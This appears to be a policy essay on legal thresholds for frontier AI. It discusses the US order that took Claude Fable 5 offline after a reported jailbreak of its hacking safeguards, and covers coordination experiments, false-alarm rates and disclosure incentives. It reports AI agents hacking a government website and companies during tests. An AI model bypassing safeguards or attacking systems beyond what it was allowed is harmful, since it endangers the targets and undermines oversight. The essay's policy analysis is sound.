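Incidents persuade people because nobody has to interpret a test score, but they don't reliably lead to lasting rules. The Option Space, a newsletter, compared past disasters to see which led to international agreements. The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 led to two binding conventions within five months. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan, and Three Mile Island in 1979 led to reforms in the United States but no treaty. Chernobyl had clearly harmed other countries, and the International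 Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and diplomatic standing to draft a treaty quickly.

The response to ozone depletion is a closer precedent for acting on a measurement. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. But scientists had described the threat in 1974, and by 1985 the United Nations had a framework for a treaty and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. These cases are a small, hand-picked sample, but they suggest that a confirmed AI threshold would achieve little if governments started work on the response only after the announcement. Unlike DuPont, AI developers also have no obvious substitute to sell.

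Attribution could also be a problem. In September, the AI evaluator Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were.

### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the only models in the table that a government forced offline. Anthropic launched both on 9 June, with Mythos the more capable. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then described a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", some of Fable's safeguards against hacking. The jailbroken model identified some software flaws and wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

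On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals everywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. About two weeks later, the department eased the order on Mythos for a list of named organisations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable began to return the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

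The legal basis was export control law, and the government did not need to declare an emergency. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China.
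- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The first provision fits badly because the order covered all foreign nationals and the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export. When someone in Paris asks Claude a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer goes to France.

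The regulations treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The government's best reply is that a rival can ask a model a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). The treatment of ordinary software weakens that reply, because the rule on releases to foreigners excludes programs in the form that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously work out their source code.

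Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority was plausible on its face. He suggested, for example, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. But he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and the letter targeted the models, not particular answers. The Harvard essay, which examines the letter, calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

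David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Both sides had reasons to present the facts as they did, but outsiders can check Anthropic's claim by giving the same task to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. A published threshold would have made such unequal treatment much harder to defend.

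Anthropic did not change Fable's core model, so a capability test would have given the same result before the suspension, on 11 June, and after it, on 2 July. Anthropic added a filter, which it says blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of test cases and sends those requests to an older model. The suspension ended because a safeguard had improved, which is how supporters of successive thresholds think restrictions should end.

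The order was also poorly matched to the danger. Under it, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who might have fixed it lost access. Officials did act within three days of the launch, faster than a process with formal tests and a hearing could have. That speed was very valuable if the danger was as serious as Sacks said, but if it was as slight as Anthropic said, hundreds of millions of people lost a product for nearly three weeks because of a false alarm.

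### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger starts

Without an enforceable law, a threshold works only if competing developers all hold back. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in climate policy with experiments published in 2012 and 2014.

People played in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips in total, a "catastrophe" cost each player €15. Players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to contribute.

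When everyone knows that the threshold is 150, players gain by cooperating. Each can give ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, at a cost of €6, and receive 150 × €0.05 = €7.50. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but causes the catastrophe and loses €15.

In another version, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the person who gives it. Including the usual €0.05, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to the giver, who paid €1 for it, but is worth €2 to the group. Everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each player does better by not contributing.

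People behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Groups usually avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. In the later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found that cooperation often returned once it was small enough. With the payoffs above, giving the last expensive chip is worthwhile only if it lowers the giver's expected loss by at least €0.95, so the range must be less than about 16 chips (15 ÷ 0.95).

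Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI safety has the same weakness, because developers disagree about which risks are unacceptable and cannot tell how the others would respond to a warning. He writes that cooperation also collapses when the consequences of crossing the threshold are uncertain. But Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups of players who knew the threshold still cooperated when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. This suggests that AI developers might agree to stop at a clearly marked danger even if they disagreed about how bad it was.

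Cooperation is probably harder for AI companies than it was for the players in the experiments. A generous player could make up for a selfish one, but nine careful companies cannot make up for a tenth that loses control of its model. The players also gained nothing by reaching the threshold first, whereas an AI company might gain a great deal. But there are few frontier developers, and they deal with one another repeatedly, with far more at stake than a few euros, which may make cooperation easier. The experiments are a good reason to distrust voluntary promises about a vague danger, but they don't show how often such promises would fail.

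A law could remove some of the uncertainty. Nobody knows at what time horizon AI becomes uncontrollable, but a legislature can still set a limit of 24 hours and punish anyone who exceeds it. Companies would then know the limit and the penalty, much like the players who knew the threshold was 150. This works only if companies can tell whether they are over the limit. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so measurement would bring back some of the uncertainty.

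Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in various scenarios and what evidence would make them do it. Some might post a bond and lose it if their trigger was met and they did nothing. The registry would address companies' doubts about one another, which is half of the problem he describes. It would not show where the danger starts, and companies that value room to negotiate would resist filing anything precise.

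### What false alarms and delay do to a trigger

Suppose a regulator reviews each frontier developer every three months, and a crossing occurs in 5% of review periods. Its test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not there has been a crossing. In 1,000 reviews, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crossing** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **No crossing** | 95 | 855 | 950 |

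Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, are true. The test is fairly good, but crossings are rare, so most alarms come from periods without one. A regulator reviewing six developers would conduct 24 reviews a year and get about 2.3 false alarms. If each alarm stopped a company's work, the rule would probably not last two years. Mengesha argues that false alarms destroy trust in triggers in general and create pressure to relax the standard.

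A second test would make a confirmed alarm much more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, two alarms in a row would be correct about 81% of the time. As with two confirming bodies, requiring both would miss more real crossings, 19% instead of 10%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model that can detect one test may well detect the other.

Confirmation takes time, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 during a three-month confirmation and 8 during a twelve-month one. A developer whose best model could do 40-hour tasks at the first alarm would have one that could do 67-hour tasks after three months and 320-hour tasks after a year. If legislators wanted a halt in force by the time AI could do 320-hour tasks, a three-month confirmation would have to start at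 about 190 hours and a twelve-month one at 40.

One cut-off therefore cannot serve for every measure. A cut-off low enough to leave time for confirmation will produce mostly false alarms, and one high enough to be reliable will come too late for preparation. A law could use two:

| | First alarm | Confirmed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that it is true** | 32% | 81% |
| **Possible measures** | Hand over test data, tighten security, and stop unattended use of the model for 60 days | Stop training more capable models until safeguards improve |
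| **When acting is worthwhile** | If a miss is at least 2.1 times as harmful as a false alarm | If a miss is at least a quarter as harmful as a false alarm |

The last row comes from the formula for setting a cut-off. The early measures place little burden on the developer, who can reverse them in a day, so a miss is easily more than twice as harmful as a false alarm. People who expect extinction would also want the halt at the first alarm, but others could support the early measures without agreeing on whether to expect extinction.

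The early measures also make the delay less dangerous. A three-month confirmation leaves less room for harm if nobody can run the model unattended while evaluators repeat their tests.

### How developers would respond to a trigger

A legal threshold affects what companies do long before they reach it. If a law halts work at 24 hours, a developer has a strong reason to reach 23 hours as fast as it can and then run thousands of copies of the model. Safety duties could instead increase in steps well below the threshold, so that most of the burden doesn't begin at a single point, and evaluators could test what many copies can do together. A compulsory wait between generations of models, like the one Amodei proposes, would also slow progress towards the threshold.

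Competition can also lead developers to cross a threshold without the required safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. If every developer followed a rule like that, one careless company would allow all the others to lower their safeguards. A national law that applied to all developers would remove domestic competition as an excuse, but not competition from abroad.

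Companies would be tempted to hide results too. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a security test in May 2026, and KTVU reports that Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic, by contrast, searched 141,000 evaluation runs for similar cases and announced the three it found. Neither company risked a compulsory halt by disclosing. Suppose an honest report would cost a developer $100 million in delays, while concealment carries a $500 million fine and a 10% chance of discovery. The expected fine is $50 million, so concealment would cost the developer less than reporting. A legislature could make the two costs equal by doubling the fine to $1 billion, or by doubling the chance of discovery with embedded evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. It could also lower the cost of honest reporting, which is another reason to keep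 the first measures mild.

Outside researchers face a similar choice. After the Fable suspension, someone who finds a jailbreak knows that reporting it could take a popular product offline. A friend of the company might keep quiet, and a competitor might report a trivial flaw as a serious one. Anthropic has since started rewarding people who report jailbreaks, but a law would also need to require officials to check how serious a flaw is before acting on it.

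Powers that never end are a particular risk with AI because a model that crosses a capability threshold stays across it. Unlike emergency powers for a hurricane, powers that last "until the danger is over" could therefore last forever. Their end has to depend on safeguards instead, as it did in practice for Fable. Expiry dates like those Cato proposes for governors would limit the damage if officials refused to accept any safeguard. But an expiry date could also release a dangerous model because a legislature was deadlocked, so a law might let the halt lapse but keep the security requirements in force.

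Finally, a threshold for emergency measures can make everything below it look safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had classed any model as Critical. Legislators can reduce this risk by keeping incident reporting and liability in force at every level, and by stating that a negative test does not prove a model safe. In the example above, one review without an alarm leaves a 0.6% chance of an undetected crossing, but after a year of 24 reviews without an alarm, the chance that at least one crossing was missed would be about 13%.
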